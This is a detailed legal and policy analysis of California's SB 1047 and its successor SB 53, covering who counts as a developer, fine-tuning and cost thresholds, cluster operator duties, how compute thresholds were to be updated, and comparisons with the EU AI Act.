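A company whose run went further than planned could find that it had missed those duties. Suppose instead that a company planned a run of 2×10^26 operations but stopped at 9×10^25 because the model had stopped improving. It had no covered model, so it was never a developer and broke no rule if it had not written a protocol. Any protocol it had written was not required.

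This makes it hard to identify when a violation occurs. Suppose a company starts the 2×10^26 run with no protocol. With 20,000 chips at the per-chip speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, it would take about five and a half months to pass 10^26 operations. Until then, the company could tell the Attorney General that no covered model existed and that it might still stop early.

The purpose of the early duties counts against this defence. A developer needed to be able to shut down training and protect the weights from theft while training was under way, so a duty that began only after five months would be of little use. The Attorney General would have relied on the company's plans, budget and chip orders to show what it was about to train. But the bill did not expressly provide that intending to train a covered model was enough.

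### Two companies fine-tuning the same model

Companies H and J from the earlier example each use 2×10^25 operations for fine-tuning. H fine-tunes A's model, and J then fine-tunes H's version. Each spends $15 million at A's price but falls short of the compute threshold.

Under the August rule, each company had to reach the threshold by its own fine-tuning, so neither H nor J is a developer if they work independently. The enrolled wording reflects that rule by tying the computing power to the person who does the fine-tuning. J's count starts at zero even though its starting model already contains H's work.

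The definition of a covered model does not require one person to have used all the computing power. It covers a model "created by fine-tuning a covered model" with enough operations, and J's version has now had 4×10^25 in total. Read literally, J's version could be a covered model that has no developer. It would also not be a derivative, because that category excludes copies with more than 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning, so A's duties for derivatives would not cover it. The better reading counts each person's run separately in all three definitions, which makes J's version a derivative and leaves A responsible for it.

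If H and J agree beforehand to split the work, they are acting in concert and together count as the developer. Their duties begin before H's run, because that run starts the joint project. Zvi Mowshowitz, like Calvin, expected courts to see through such an arrangement.

Less formal cooperation is harder to judge. Suppose H publishes its version with a note inviting others to continue, and J does so without contacting H. An open invitation is hardly an agreement, so J is probably not acting in concert with H. Suppose instead that H finishes on its own and hires J a year later. The joint project then consists only of J's 2×10^25 operations, and the two companies stay below the threshold unless the Attorney General can show that they planned this from the start.

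Common ownership did not by itself settle who counted as a developer. The bill let a court make affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and that structure would prevent the state from recovering penalties or damages. This provision determined who paid for a violation, so even if H and J were subsidiaries of one parent, the Attorney General would first have had to show that somebody was a developer, most likely by arguing that H and J had acted in concert.

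### Services, contractors, hosts and buyers

Many companies fine-tune models without handling the weights. For example, Company P, an insurer, might upload its claims records to A's paid fine-tuning service, and A would run the job on its own machines. If the job is of ordinary size, it hardly matters which company performed the fine-tuning. P has no duties, and A already has duties for the copy because A controls it.

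The question matters if P orders a job of 4×10^25 operations from A for $30 million. A runs the machines, but P chooses the data and pays for the computing power. Calvin describes a fine-tuner as a person who "uses" compute, which fits P. The bill's section on computing clusters also suggests that the customer is the trainer, because it refers to a customer that intends to use the cluster "to train a covered model". Renting out chips therefore did not make their owner the trainer.

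However, A supplies the model and the training software as well as the chips, and P may never receive the weights, in which case it could not protect them or shut the model down. A court that wanted the duties to fall on someone able to carry them out would probably have treated A as the developer, or A and P together as a group acting in concert.

A service that fine-tunes open-weight models for many customers would not have become a developer through volume alone, because the thresholds applied to each model separately. If it runs 100 jobs of 10^24 operations each on the same open-weight model, it performs 10^26 operations in total, but it produces 100 separate models, each costing $750,000 to fine-tune.

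The word "performs" is also hard to apply when a company hires another to train a model from scratch. Suppose a bank pays a laboratory $150 million to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. If the laboratory designs the model, runs the training and delivers the finished weights, the laboratory is the natural developer. If the bank's own staff run the project and the laboratory only lends engineers, the natural developer is the bank. The enrolled text supports this second conclusion. It required a developer to ensure that its "employees and contractors" followed the safety protocol, which implies that a developer could train a model through people it did not employ.

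If only the laboratory counted as the developer, nobody would have a duty to be able to shut down the bank's copy after delivery. The shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled, and by then the bank would hold the weights and the laboratory might have no copy. The Attorney General could have argued that the bank and the laboratory acted in concert, since they agreed on the whole project before it began.

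Hosting or buying a finished model did not make anyone a developer, because neither involves training. A cloud marketplace that stores A's model and sells access to it would not be a developer, nor would a hospital that pays for that access. The table compares the results under the June and enrolled definitions.

| Person | 5 June definition | Enrolled definition |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trains a covered model on its own cluster | Developer, unless the exclusion for clusters applied | Developer |
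| Company C, which fine-tunes with 4×10^25 operations | Developer as creator, unless it was an application developer using a sourced model | Developer |
| Cloud marketplace that hosts the model | Excluded as an infrastructure platform | Not a developer |
| Hospital that pays for access | Excluded as an end-user | Not a developer |
| Company that buys the finished model outright | Developer as owner | Not a developer |
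| Bank that hires a laboratory to train a model | Developer as owner, alongside the laboratory | Depends on who runs the training |

Unlike the enrolled text, the older definition covered a company that bought a model outright. If company A sold its weights and machines to a buyer and then closed down, the enrolled text would give the buyer no developer duties, even if it ran the model as A had, because it had done no training. A would still be the developer but would no longer exist. In a merger, the merged company would normally inherit A's obligations.

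### Two mismatches with "covered model"

The definition of "developer" mentioned fine-tuning a covered model *or a derivative*, while the definition of a covered model left derivatives out.

The mismatch between the definitions seems to have arisen through amendment. The Assembly committee's June draft referred only to covered models in its definitions of "developer", "fine-tuning" and "covered model". By the final version, the Legislature had added derivatives to the first two but not to the third. These additions are also the best argument for a broad reading, because courts try to avoid readings that leave words without effect. If fine-tuning a derivative could never create a covered model, the words "or covered model derivative" in the definition of "developer" would have no effect.

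The definitions of covered model and developer also set slightly different thresholds. A fine-tuned model was a covered model if the run used computing power "equal to or greater than" 3×10^25 operations, but its maker was a developer only if the run used a quantity "greater than" that amount. A model fine-tuned with exactly 3×10^25 operations would therefore have been covered but had no developer. The June draft had avoided this by requiring only a "sufficient" quantity. The effect would have been negligible, because real runs don't stop on an exact round number.

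A more practical difficulty was that the definition referred to "the amount specified in subdivision (e)", but subdivision (e) contained two compute figures and two dollar figures. *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, a guide on the legal publishing site JD Supra, calls the definition "rather straightforward" and gives the amounts in brackets as $100 million and $10 million. A reader who used only those dollar figures would wrongly conclude that H and J, which spent $15 million each, were both developers.

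### Who answered for a modified model

The Assembly committee described a point at which responsibility for a model passed to the fine-tuner, and a contract could not change that point. The enrolled text voided any term that shifted liability for a violation to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a developer could not have published its weights under a licence that made every user accept the developer's liability.

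The transfer was less complete than the committee's description suggests. After C's run, A no longer had duties for C's model as a derivative, but it kept its duties for its own model. If A had ignored an obvious danger and C's model later caused a disaster, the Attorney General could have sued C over the new model and A over the release of its own model.

Supporters of open-weight models objected mainly to developers' responsibility for derivatives below the threshold. A week before the August amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that someone "will not use their program to draft a ransom note". They argued that makers of general-purpose tools could not control their users without harming rights such as privacy. They objected in particular to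 the duty to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives that other people would create later.

Other opponents made the point in legal terms. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warning of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, recommended in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers' obligations be limited to situations where they have control.

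The enrolled bill required developers to protect against unsafe modifications of their models, but this duty did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded. Some critics described the duties as broader than they were. Context Fund, for example, objected to a "requirement to prevent downstream modifications" of models.

The August amendments responded to the ransom-note objection by replacing "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care and excluding harms "not caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative. A criminal who writes a ransom note with A's model could have written it without the model, so A's release did not materially enable the crime. A ransom note is also far below the level of a critical harm. Wiener also told reporters that developers were not responsible if someone changed an open model into what was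 effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024).

Wiener's statement is accurate only if "different" refers to computing power. Someone who spends $3 removing A's safeguards may end up with a model that behaves very differently, but it still counted as A's model under the bill's duty of care.

The word "release" in the limit on harms also weakened the protection it gave A. Suppose a criminal downloads A's weights, removes the safeguards for $3 and uses the model to make a biological weapon that he could not have made otherwise. Publishing the weights was a release, and it materially enabled the attack. A could not avoid liability just by pointing out that someone else had modified the model, but it could do so by showing that it had taken reasonable care, for example by testing how easily its safeguards could be removed and what the model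 could do without them.

Under the AI Alliance's proposal, A's responsibility for downloaded copies would have ended when it published the weights, because it has no control over those copies. This would have applied even if A had known that a cheap modification would make them dangerous. The objection is much stronger for harms that a developer could not have foreseen, but the standard of reasonable care already accounted for that.

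After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, praised the improvements but wrote that the bill would still push companies towards closed development of highly capable models. Zoe Lofgren had earlier predicted, in a statement quoted by the magazine Reason, that "The natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might keep some models from open release, but thought this would happen only if a model created a risk of catastrophe that reasonable care could not reduce. He thought companies should not publish such models.

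Their disagreement is partly about the bill's likely effects. If few future models are dangerous in this way, the bill would have stopped few releases, but a cautious company might have withheld harmless models too, because it could not be sure how a court would judge its precautions. They also disagree about values. Lofgren and Eshoo gave great weight to the competition and research that open models support, while Mowshowitz was willing to lose some of that to avoid a disaster.

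The letter from Lofgren and Eshoo also criticised the bill for restricting the open release of derivatives, which people could publish in another state, but the restriction applied only to developers. Company L, which spent $15 million teaching A's model to draft contracts, could have published its version from California with no duties under the bill. A would have been accountable for whether it had taken reasonable care.

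### Cluster operators

A company that rented out a large computing cluster had duties even if it was not a developer. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to check again whenever the customer made another purchase of that size. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training or models. Penalties were up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

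The operator of a computing cluster did not have to refuse customers or read their safety protocols, but it did have to know how much computing power was enough to train a covered model. The bill did not specify whether that meant 10^26 operations or the 3×10^25 that was enough for fine-tuning. A careful operator would have used the lower figure, since it could not easily tell whether a customer was training a model from scratch or fine-tuning one.

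A laboratory that trained only its own models on its own cluster had no customers to check and counted only as a developer. This removed the doubt that the Assembly committee had raised about OpenAI.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* leaves auditors out of its list of people with obligations. Developers had to hire these auditors, who could also face penalties, for instance for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in an audit report.

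### SB 53's "frontier developer"

SB 53, the 2025 successor law, places its duties on a "frontier developer", and a company can become one when it starts training a model. A company that starts a training run of 2×10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, and it can't claim during training that no such model exists yet.

SB 53 has no separate threshold at which someone who fine-tunes another developer's model counts as the developer of the new version. Because the law counts operations cumulatively, every fine-tuned copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is also over 10^26. If that alone made someone a frontier developer, a student who spent $3 on fine-tuning such a model would be one.

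A frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The natural reading is that this means the person's own computing power. On that reading, the student is not a frontier developer, having used almost none. Neither is C, which has used 4×10^25 operations, although it would have had every developer duty under SB 1047. C would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself to become a frontier developer.

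SB 53 also does not make A responsible for derivatives as SB 1047 did. According to a California Legislature analysis of the September 2025 amendments, the law requires large frontier developers, a group defined by revenue, to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. These duties concern a developer's own models and conduct. A fine-tuner whose run falls between the student's $3 and 10^26 operations therefore has no duties under SB 53, and the law does not expressly require A to guard against what that fine-tuner might do.

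## How the thresholds were to be updated from 2027

SB 1047 fixed its two compute thresholds only until the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, was to set both by regulation. The enrolled bill put the procedure in a new section 11547.6 of the Government Code.

### The yearly regulation

The agency had to issue its first regulation by 1 January 2027 and another every year after that. Each had to set the training compute that a model had to exceed, and the fine-tuning compute that it had to meet, to be covered. The agency could presumably have kept 10^26 if it still thought that figure was right. Thresholds issued early would not have applied until 2027, because the statutory figures applied until the end of 2026.

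The updated definition had to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". It also had to apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harms. In choosing the numbers, the agency had to take into account:

- the computing power used to train covered models that had turned out to be reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm
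- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies

The regulation was to take effect only after the Board of Frontier Models approved it. From 1 January 2026 the Board was to have nine members. The Governor would appoint five, subject to Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two, whose backgrounds the bill did not specify.

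The bill let the Board approve or refuse a figure but not write its own. Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. That would have made the industry seat hard to fill, since an employee with shares in a laboratory that trained covered models would presumably have been ineligible. Members also served "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on instructions, since a Governor who disliked a vote could have replaced five of the nine.

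If the agency adopted no regulation before 1 January 2027, the 2024 figures would have remained in force until it did. The same rule applied to the definition of a covered model derivative. A deadlock between the agency and the Board in the first year would therefore have kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill set no default for later years, but a regulation normally stays in force until another replaces it.

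The default rule depended on when the agency adopted a regulation, but the regulation took effect only when the Board approved it. If the agency had adopted a figure of 2×10^26 in December 2026 and the Board had approved it in March, there would have been no compute threshold for about three months under a literal reading. The 2024 figures would have lapsed on 1 January because the agency had adopted a regulation, and the new figure would not have applied until March. A court would surely have kept the old figures in place until the new one took effect.

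The definition that was to apply from 2027 also covered a model trained using "a quantity of computing power determined by" the agency. It omitted the words "greater than", but the Government Code section expressed the same requirement by describing a threshold that a model "shall exceed".

### Why the figures could move

SB 1047's 5 June text gave no one the power to change the definition of a covered model. The Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, would only have issued guidance to help developers tell whether a model was covered. In its 18 June amendments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a power to change the compute thresholds, and used two cases to explain it.

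In the first case, models below the threshold become dangerous. The committee thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. But training data was becoming more useful and developers were designing models more carefully, so a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause one. The committee pointed out that the European Union had already set its threshold at 10^25.

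In the second case, models above the threshold prove harmless. The committee wrote that in five years it might make no sense to rigorously test models of 10^26 operations when models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 existed. It was partly concerned that paperwork about harmless models would overwhelm the Division.

The committee also recognised how much power the Division would have, since it would decide who was subject to the law and, by accrediting auditors, how strictly the law applied to them. It therefore placed the Division under a five-member Board.

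In August, Wiener's side removed the Division from the bill. Calvin explained that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency would take over setting the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board would grow to nine members, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and would approve the agency's rules instead of supervising the Division.

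The June draft required the Division to publish the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts every year. The enrolled text dropped the Division and did not assign this duty to anyone else, so developers would have had to calculate the current cost threshold from the price index themselves.

### From "greatest risk" to "significant risk"

The June draft required the updated definition to apply to models that posed the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, which would have meant comparing models with one another. The enrolled text changed this to "significant risk", which depends on how dangerous each model is on its own.

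Suppose tests in 2029 show that models trained with 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 operations could all help someone build a biological weapon, and that the largest would do so most reliably. The June wording would have let the agency set the threshold just below 10^28, because the largest models posed the greatest risk. The enrolled wording would have required it to keep the 10^26 models covered, because they still posed a significant risk.

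If none of the three sizes were dangerous, the June wording would still have covered the largest models, because they would pose the greatest risk, however small. The enrolled wording would have pushed the agency to raise the threshold above all three sizes. The change therefore made the bill stricter if many models were dangerous and more lenient if none were. The bill did not define "significant", so the agency and the Board would have had to judge how much risk was enough.

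### How far the agency could move them

The committee described the agency's discretion as "considerably constrained". The tightest constraint was that only the Legislature could change the $100 million and $10 million cost thresholds. A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, so once the compute threshold fell below what $100 million would buy, lowering it further would have covered no more models.

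At $2 per hour for an H100 chip and the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, $100 million buys about 6×10^25 operations. Lowering the compute threshold for training by more than 38 per cent would therefore have had no further effect, because models also had to meet the $100 million cost threshold. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning by almost 80 per cent before the $10 million cost threshold had the same result.

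The table repeats the calculation at other prices, ignoring inflation. A newer chip that does four times as much work per hour as an H100 and costs $4 an hour is equivalent to an H100 at $1 an hour.

| Price of one H100 hour, or the same work on a newer chip | Lowest training figure with any effect | Lowest fine-tuning figure with any effect |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 3.1×10^25 | 3.1×10^24 |
| $2 | 6.2×10^25 | 6.2×10^24 |
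| $1 | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^25 |
| $0.50 | 2.5×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 |

Most developers had moved to newer chips by 2026. If these had halved the cost of computing to the equivalent of $1 per H100 hour, the agency's first regulation could not have extended the training test to more models, because the cost test alone would have excluded every model trained with less than 1.2×10^26 operations. The agency could still have lowered the fine-tuning threshold by about 60 per cent.

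The updates could not have covered the committee's first case, a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, because training it would cost too little. The cost would be about $16 million at $2 per H100 hour and $33 million at $4, and would reach $100 million only if the hourly price exceeded $12. The committee warned that the dollar figure could become a problem if computing became cheaper, but did not mention that covering such a model would already require new legislation.

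The agency faced no similar limit on raising the training figure. It could have set the figure at 10^27 operations, at which training would cost about $1.6 billion at $2 an hour, as long as the Board agreed and the "significant risk" standard allowed it. A higher figure would also have narrowed the fine-tuning rule, which applied only to models that were already covered. Company A's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, would not be covered at a threshold of 10^27, so nobody could create a new covered model by fine-tuning it.

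In practice, the agency had wide power to narrow the bill's coverage but little power to widen it. This suits people who mainly fear that regulators will extend the rules to small companies, but it works badly if the main danger is that developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. The similar-performance clause had addressed that danger.

The agency's power also covered only the numbers, so it could not have replaced operations with a test of what a model can do. It is less clear whether the agency could have issued a regulation on how to count operations, for example in an abandoned training run. It would have had a fair argument that it could, because a figure means little without a counting method.

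### The evidence it had to consider

The evidence about harm was to come from covered models that someone had identified as dangerous, so it could support raising the threshold more easily than lowering it. If tests showed that a model trained with 3×10^26 operations was dangerous and one trained with 1.5×10^26 was not, the agency could consider a threshold of about 2×10^26. A dangerous model trained with 8×10^25 operations would not count under this factor because it was not a covered model. The agency could still consider it as part of the "scientific literature", but nobody had a duty to test such a model or report on it.

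Under the 5 June text, the Division had to consider covered models both with and without hazardous capabilities. The committee's rewrite removed the requirement to consider models without such capabilities, although one of its two reasons for changing the threshold was that covered models might prove harmless.

The bill did not specify who would identify the dangerous models. Under the June draft, developers would have sent their certifications to the same Division that set the thresholds. After the bill changed in August, they would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General, who could also demand unredacted protocols and audit reports. The Government Operations Agency had no express right to see these documents and might have had to work from the redacted versions that developers published. It would also have had few examples of dangerous models, because the bill would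 almost certainly have barred developers from releasing a model reasonably likely to cause a critical harm.

The federal factor would have been of little use by the first deadline, because the obvious federal threshold, the one in President Biden's executive order, was no longer in force after January 2025. The factor did not include foreign thresholds, so the agency could have considered the European figure only as one of the "widely accepted" international standards, and it is doubtful that one jurisdiction's number qualifies.

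### Models trained before a change

The enrolled text had no rule for a model trained under one threshold and still offered after the threshold changed. The cost test used prices at the start of training, so a model's cost did not change afterwards, but the compute test did not specify a date.

Suppose the agency raises the threshold to 5×10^26 operations from January 2027, and a company still sells access to a model it trained in 2025 with 2×10^26. From 2027, "covered model" means a model that meets the agency's threshold, so on a literal reading the company's model is no longer covered. The company could cancel its annual audit and stop reporting safety incidents, even though the model hasn't changed. That would be the right result if the agency had raised the threshold because tests showed such models to be harmless.

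Lowering the threshold raises a harder problem. Suppose Company Q trains a model in 2026 with 9×10^25 operations at a cost of $146 million, and the agency then lowers the figure to 7×10^25. Q's model becomes a covered model, and Q becomes a developer that did not write a safety protocol before training. Courts usually presume that a law does not apply to past conduct, so Q would probably not have faced a penalty for lacking one. But the duties to hire an auditor and report incidents concern present conduct, and the Attorney General could have argued that they applied to Q from the day the new figure took effect.

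A run that began in November 2026 and ended in March 2027 would have raised the same question, and the safest course for a developer would have been to comply with the stricter figure. The agency could probably have solved most of these problems by stating that each new figure applied only to training that started after it took effect. The bill did not require it to do so, or to give developers a minimum period of notice.

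### A fixed number or an agency's judgement

A fixed threshold lets companies plan, because developers buy chips and book data centres well in advance. A threshold that can change every January could change after a developer has set its budget but before training starts. The committee made a related argument when it reassured critics that the $100 million figure was "baked into the definition" and that only the Legislature could change it. The $10 million figure gave people who fine-tune open models the same assurance, regardless of who sat on the Board.

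A fixed number also leaves elected lawmakers to decide which models the law covers. Under SB 1047, a Governor hostile to the law could have appointed a majority of the Board and allowed a threshold so high that the law covered almost no models, without a vote in either house. The "significant risk" standard would have given opponents of that threshold grounds to sue, but a court would probably have deferred to the agency on a technical question.

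The main argument for letting an agency update the thresholds is that the technology changes faster than legislatures act. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July 2025, Newsom demanded that any framework "keep pace with the technology itself". A threshold that was sensible in 2024 can become arbitrary within a few years, and an agency can hire people to follow the evidence. Even if the threshold stays the same in the statute, the law's effect changes, because cheaper computing and better methods change which models fall above or below it.

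As a compromise, SB 1047 let the agency set the compute thresholds but left the dollar thresholds to the Legislature. This protected small developers well but helped the agency less, because the compute threshold would often not have decided whether a model was covered.

### What SB 53 and the European Union did instead

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a similar mechanism. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, and the 10^26 figure would stay in force if no regulation was issued. If the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to report this to the Legislature with a proposal, but could not bring those developers under the law without new legislation.

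Lawmakers removed this power before the final vote. The committee's September analysis lists the change among those meant to address opponents' concerns. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the Department of Technology to review recent developments by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department then reports to the Legislature on whether the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer need changing.

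Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any update the department recommends. An article on the legal site Lawfare overstates the department's power by saying it "can update" the definition. If the department recommends a new figure on 1 January 2027 and lawmakers pass an ordinary bill that year, the change would take effect in 2028. SB 1047's agency could have had a new figure in force a year earlier.

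The department's instructions also differ from those in SB 1047 because it must aim for a definition that covers foundation models "at the frontier". This relative standard is closer to the June draft's "greatest risk". As the largest models grow, the standard would tend to raise the threshold, even if older models remain dangerous. The Legislature accepted this, finding that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be needed.

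SB 1047 only required its agency to consider federal thresholds, but SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes common standards as the practical way to avoid a patchwork of state definitions. It cites a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and instead covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

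The department could use its report to clarify who counts as a developer when a company fine-tunes another company's model. Lawfare notes that if SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. If SB 53 does not count compute cumulatively, companies that build products on open-weight models could avoid the law while offering capabilities near the frontier. Lawfare suggests counting all the compute used to train a model, including fine-tuning, but narrowing which companies qualify as frontier developers.

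In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block by objecting within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Because the Act has no cost threshold, the Commission could lower the figure to 10^24 and cover every general-purpose model above it.

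| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, as enacted | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the definition | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Attorney General | Legislature, after the Department of Technology's recommendation | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Main limit on covering more | Cost thresholds fixed by statute | No smaller or trailing developers without new legislation | None, since it takes a new law | Must reflect the state of the art |
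| If nobody acts | 10^26 continues | 10^26 continues | 10^26 continues | 10^25 continues |

The California Department of Technology does not appear to have published any recommendation by early December 2026. Its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date, and the register showed no filing in August.

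Newsom released a separate set of proposals on 18 November 2026, from a panel of four experts he had convened that autumn. They include independent testing of models and a power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor's announcement, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces, also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Neither account mentions a change to SB 53's compute or revenue thresholds. The announcement calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", so lawmakers who take up the proposals would have to decide whether the new duties apply only above 10^26 operations.

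## Whether training scale was the right test

Regular updates keep a threshold useful only if it measures the right thing. SB 1047 measured the scale of training, in operations and in dollars. The case for doing so has four premises:

- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
- Dangerous capabilities therefore appear first in the largest models.
- A company can estimate its compute and cost before it starts training.
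- Few companies can afford training on that scale, so the rules burden few.

Heim and Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended this reasoning in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They thought compute was the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but a poor way to decide what a developer must then do about them. Sara Hooker, who headed the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that trains language models, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Both papers appeared while SB 1047 was before the Legislature, and some of their evidence is now out of date.

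### The Governor's objection

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question in the debate was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or by a system's actual risks. He argued that covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it".

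So he thought the bill covered both too little and too much. These complaints are consistent if a model's size has little to do with its danger. He needed to establish that, but his message does not name a small model that was dangerous.

Biology offers the most plausible candidates for dangerous models that SB 1047 would have missed. Heim and Koessler estimated that specialised biological tools, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2, generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models. Hooker mentions xTrimoPGLM, a biology model trained with about six times the 10^23 operations that President Biden's order set as its threshold for such models. At the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $1 million. SB 1047's thresholds were more than 160 times higher on compute and 100 times higher on cost.

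Newsom was therefore right about the gap, but lowering the threshold would not have been a good way to close it. A general limit of 6×10^23 operations would cover any company with a million dollars to spend on training. Heim and Koessler also doubted that compute predicts the abilities of biological tools, which depend much more on the quality of the data. Hooker thought the models near or above the 10^23 limit did not look decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A legislature worried about biological tools needs a separate rule for them, but the lack of one did not justify leaving the largest general models without a rule.

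The objection about deployment concerns a different kind of harm. A hospital's use of a model to rank patients matters a great deal for discrimination but very little for whether somebody could use the same model to design a weapon. Heim and Koessler argued that rules on bias and fairness should apply at the point of use, as in the EU AI Act, and should not depend on compute. Newsom wrote in the same message that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks, so California did not need SB 1047 to cover those too.

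Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that regulating use means letting companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then telling people what they may do with them, with no way to enforce those limits. This reply is strong for a model whose weights anyone can download, but weaker for one that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can refuse requests and close accounts.

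### More compute and more capability

Developers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as they train it with more compute. These patterns, called scaling laws, are the main evidence for the first premise. Heim and Koessler traced the reasoning in three steps: more compute correlates with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy for risk". If each correlation were 0.9 and the deviations at each step were unrelated, compute would correlate with risk at only about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

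Hooker's main evidence was that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, with only 4.5 per cent as many. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the average of the best daily scores for models of up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years.

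These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they look. They compare models by number of weights rather than training operations, and a model with a tenth of the weights trained on ten times as much text uses the same compute. Most also compare a newer model with an older one. They show convincingly that developers learned to get better performance from a model of a given size, but not that a developer in 2024 could have trained a smaller model as good as its own best large one.

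Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* acknowledged that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but said the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed that larger models were still generally better, with some exceptions among specialised models, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a response to a draft of the state's policy report.

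Hooker's second argument is harder to answer. She says researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so no legislature can know whether 10^26 is the right threshold. The laws and orders she examined contained no justification for their thresholds. Wiener did give the Senate Judiciary Committee a reason for his, which was that models trained with about 10^25 operations showed warning signs. That is a reason to be careful above 10^25, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^26.

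Heim and Koessler drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty about what larger models can do. Nobody has examined the abilities of a model larger than any before it, so they argued that such a model should be tested first. On that view, lawmakers can set a threshold just above the largest existing models without predicting where danger begins. Hooker's argument would defeat a law that treated 10^26 operations as the point where models become dangerous, but it is a weaker objection to a law that used the threshold to decide which models developers had to assess. SB 1047 mostly did the latter, since its ban on release depended on the risk that the developer's assessment revealed and not on the number of operations alone.

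### GPT-5 and the largest models

The second premise, that danger appears first in the largest models, has looked weaker since 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the stage after the main run and includes reinforcement learning. Epoch stressed that the exact numbers were uncertain and thought GPT-6 would probably break the pattern.

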